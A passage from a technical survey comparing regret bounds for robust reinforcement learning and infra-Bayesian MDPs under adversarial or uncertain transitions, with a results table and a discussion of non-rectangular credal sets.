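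The best policy in hindsight earns at least the maximin value, so these bounds also limit regret against the maximin value when Nature fixes one set of transition probabilities per episode. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the bound improves to H√((SA)^{Λ+1} T). In the same example, this improved bound is smaller than Appel and Kosoy's when there are one or two adversarial steps, but larger when there are three.

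A different approach limits the adversary's total effect. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) proves regret of order √T + C, where C measures how much the transitions deviate over the whole run, and the agent doesn't need to know C. This bound suits a system that is rarely disturbed. But if people interfere with a household robot in every episode, C grows in proportion to T and the bound guarantees nothing. In an infra-MDP with a wide credal set for the people, such interference adds no regret.

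Learning is also easier when the agent sees its opponent's moves, because it can then count transitions to estimate how the next state depends on both players' moves. The polynomial-time algorithm of Xie and colleagues has regret of order √(H³S³A³B³T) against the maximin value, where B is the number of moves available to the opponent. For this to apply to the tiger model, the conservation group would have to observe each year's extinction risk, but it sees only whether the tigers survive.

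Lu and colleagues combine a visible opponent with a ball around each transition distribution. They explain that these two adversaries can't simply be merged into one player, because the opponent moves without seeing the agent's current action, while the worst transition distribution may differ for each action. The opponent's choice is therefore s-rectangular, while the choice of transition distribution is rectangular in states, actions and the opponent's moves. If the worst state has value 0, their regret bound is min(H, 1/ρ) · HS√(ABT).

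### The results compared

The table omits constants and logarithms and assumes rewards or losses between 0 and 1 at each step. "Robust value" means the result compares worst-case values, and "maximin" means it compares the agent's actual reward with the maximin value. Dashes mark rows where the comparison leaves out running time.

| Result | What the agent knows | Where data come from | What Nature may do | Benchmark | Rate | Efficient? |
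|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Shape and radius of the balls | Simulator of the nominal MDP | Pick the worst member of each ball, after training | Robust value | min(L, 1/ρ)L²SA/ε² samples | Yes |
| Blanchet and colleagues | Shape and radius | Fixed record | Same | Robust value | CH⁴S²A/ε² samples | – |
| Lu and colleagues, no extra assumption | Shape and radius | Own episodes in the nominal MDP | Same | Robust value | At least ρHT | No method works |
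| Lu and colleagues, worst state worth 0 | Shape and radius | Own episodes in the nominal MDP | Same | Robust value | √(min(H, 1/ρ)H²SAT) | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Shape, radius and a class of value functions | Own episodes in the nominal MDP | Same, without new next states | Robust value | Sublinear, independent of S and A | – |
| Lim and colleagues | Possible sets, but not which pairs are adversarial | Nature's play | Choose at every visit to an adversarial pair | Maximin | S√(H³AT) | Yes |
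| Tian and colleagues | States and actions | Nature's play, choices unseen | Choose at every visit | Maximin | H²(SAT²)^(1/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | States and actions | Nature's play, choices unseen | Choose at every visit | Maximin | H²√(S³AT) | No; open whether possible |
| Xie and colleagues | The opponent's possible moves | Play, with moves seen | Choose at every visit | Maximin | √(H³S³A³B³T) | Yes |
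| Lu and colleagues, robust game | Opponent's moves, shape and radius | Play in the nominal game, with moves seen | Opponent adapts between episodes; worst member of each ball in evaluation | Robust value | min(H, 1/ρ)HS√(ABT) | Yes |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Which Λ steps are adversarial | Play | Change transitions at those steps in each episode | Hindsight | H√(S^(2Λ+1)A^(Λ+1)T) | Only for small Λ |
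| *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* | States and actions | Play | Deviate by C in total | Hindsight | √T + C | – |
| Wang and colleagues | States and actions | Play | Change all transitions in each episode | Hindsight | √((SA)^H T) | No |

Ordinary MDPs are infra-MDPs, so no learner for the whole class can beat the best rate for ordinary MDPs, √(H³SAT). Appel and Kosoy's bound exceeds this by a factor of S√H, which is about 32 with 10 states and 10 steps. Part of this factor may arise because the learner doesn't know the sets, and part because the proof isn't tight.

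### What carries over

Most robust-learning algorithms rely on observed frequencies converging to the nominal probabilities. When the data come from Nature's own play, there may be no fixed probabilities for them to converge to, and the three-action example shows that an agent that relies on them can perform badly. Those algorithms' bounds therefore don't extend directly to infra-MDPs. The test of Lim and colleagues does work with such data, and so does their assumption that lets an agent learn without restarts. Both are natural starting points for infra-MDP learners that can't restart.

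An infra-Bayesian learner, however, doesn't need to know the radius of the ball. It can treat balls of different sizes as separate hypotheses and learn which it can rely on. But this helps only if the agent keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, because data from the nominal MDP are equally consistent with every radius. Low regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense also doesn't show that a policy would perform well in a harsher environment. Lu and colleagues evaluate each policy by its worst case, so they can turn low robust regret into a guarantee for a policy that is deployed unchanged.

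Learning from a fixed record has no direct counterpart for arbitrary unknown credal sets, because a record of any length may fail to identify the credal set. The groups in the earlier example don't know whether anti-poaching measures keep the yearly extinction risk at 0.06 or only somewhere between 0.06 and 0.3. A record in which the risk was always 0.06 fits both hypotheses, however long it is. If the two call for different policies, a group that must choose once from the record may choose the wrong one. Learners that keep observing new populations can rely on the measures and change policy if results get worse. Robust learning from records avoids the problem by assuming the radius of the uncertainty set.

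Function approximation is more developed in robust reinforcement learning than in infra-Bayesianism, where the closest counterpart is the work on linear bandits with credal sets, a setting without states. Robust learning also has results for the average-reward criterion, some using data from a nominal MDP and others, by Lim and colleagues, using data from Nature's play.

Robust learning has less theory for unknown sets of any shape. Appel and Kosoy cite the 2013 work as an example of learning from the actual robust MDP, but call it a very narrow special case of their own work, because each set is either a single distribution or a set the agent already knows.

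### Sets that aren't rectangular

Appel and Kosoy's general framework is not limited to infra-MDPs. A hypothesis assigns to each policy a convex set of distributions over a whole episode, and this set need not be rectangular. For example, if each episode is one round of the two-toss game, a hypothesis can require both tosses to have the same bias t. The benchmark is then 1 per episode, compared with 0.4 for the rectangular hull.

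However, Nature chooses again in each episode, so a hypothesis can't require t to stay the same from one episode to the next. In the guessing game, suppose the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 and each guess is an episode. If one hypothesis contains both biases, Nature can switch between them and the benchmark is only 0.5. A modeller who believes that the bias never changes can use two hypotheses, one for each bias. Each has a benchmark of 0.8, and an agent with low regret on both hypotheses wins at a rate approaching 0.8. An unknown quantity therefore belongs in the credal set only if it can change between episodes. Otherwise, each of its possible values should have its own hypothesis.

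Some links fit neither place, such as a bias that drifts slowly. Both fixed-bias hypotheses are then false, and the hypothesis that allows any change guarantees only 0.5. The same problem arises if Nature may interfere in at most ten of a thousand episodes. Treating the whole run as a single episode would let a hypothesis express these limits, but the agent would then have no further episodes in which to use what it learned.

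Links within an episode can also make learning very slow. Appel and Kosoy's general theorem still applies, but the bound of order √T for infra-MDPs relies on a coefficient they calculated for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The lock game shows that no bound polynomial in H can hold for every class of hypotheses in the framework. If each hypothesis names one code and leaves the relabelling of the states to chance, the benchmark is the reward of an agent that knows the code, and finding the code still takes on the order of 2^H episodes. The decision-estimation coefficient must be enormous, because almost every policy the agent tries leaves nearly all the codes possible. The estimates are not the cause, since the betting market's inaccuracy is at most about 26 with 30 steps and δ = 0.01.

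Links between actions in the same state are much less harmful. In the games of Tian and colleagues, the opponent chooses without seeing the agent's current action, so one choice can determine the outcomes of all the actions. Their bound doesn't depend on the number of choices available to the opponent, so it also covers s-rectangular sets with dynamic Nature, at the slower rate of T^(2/3).
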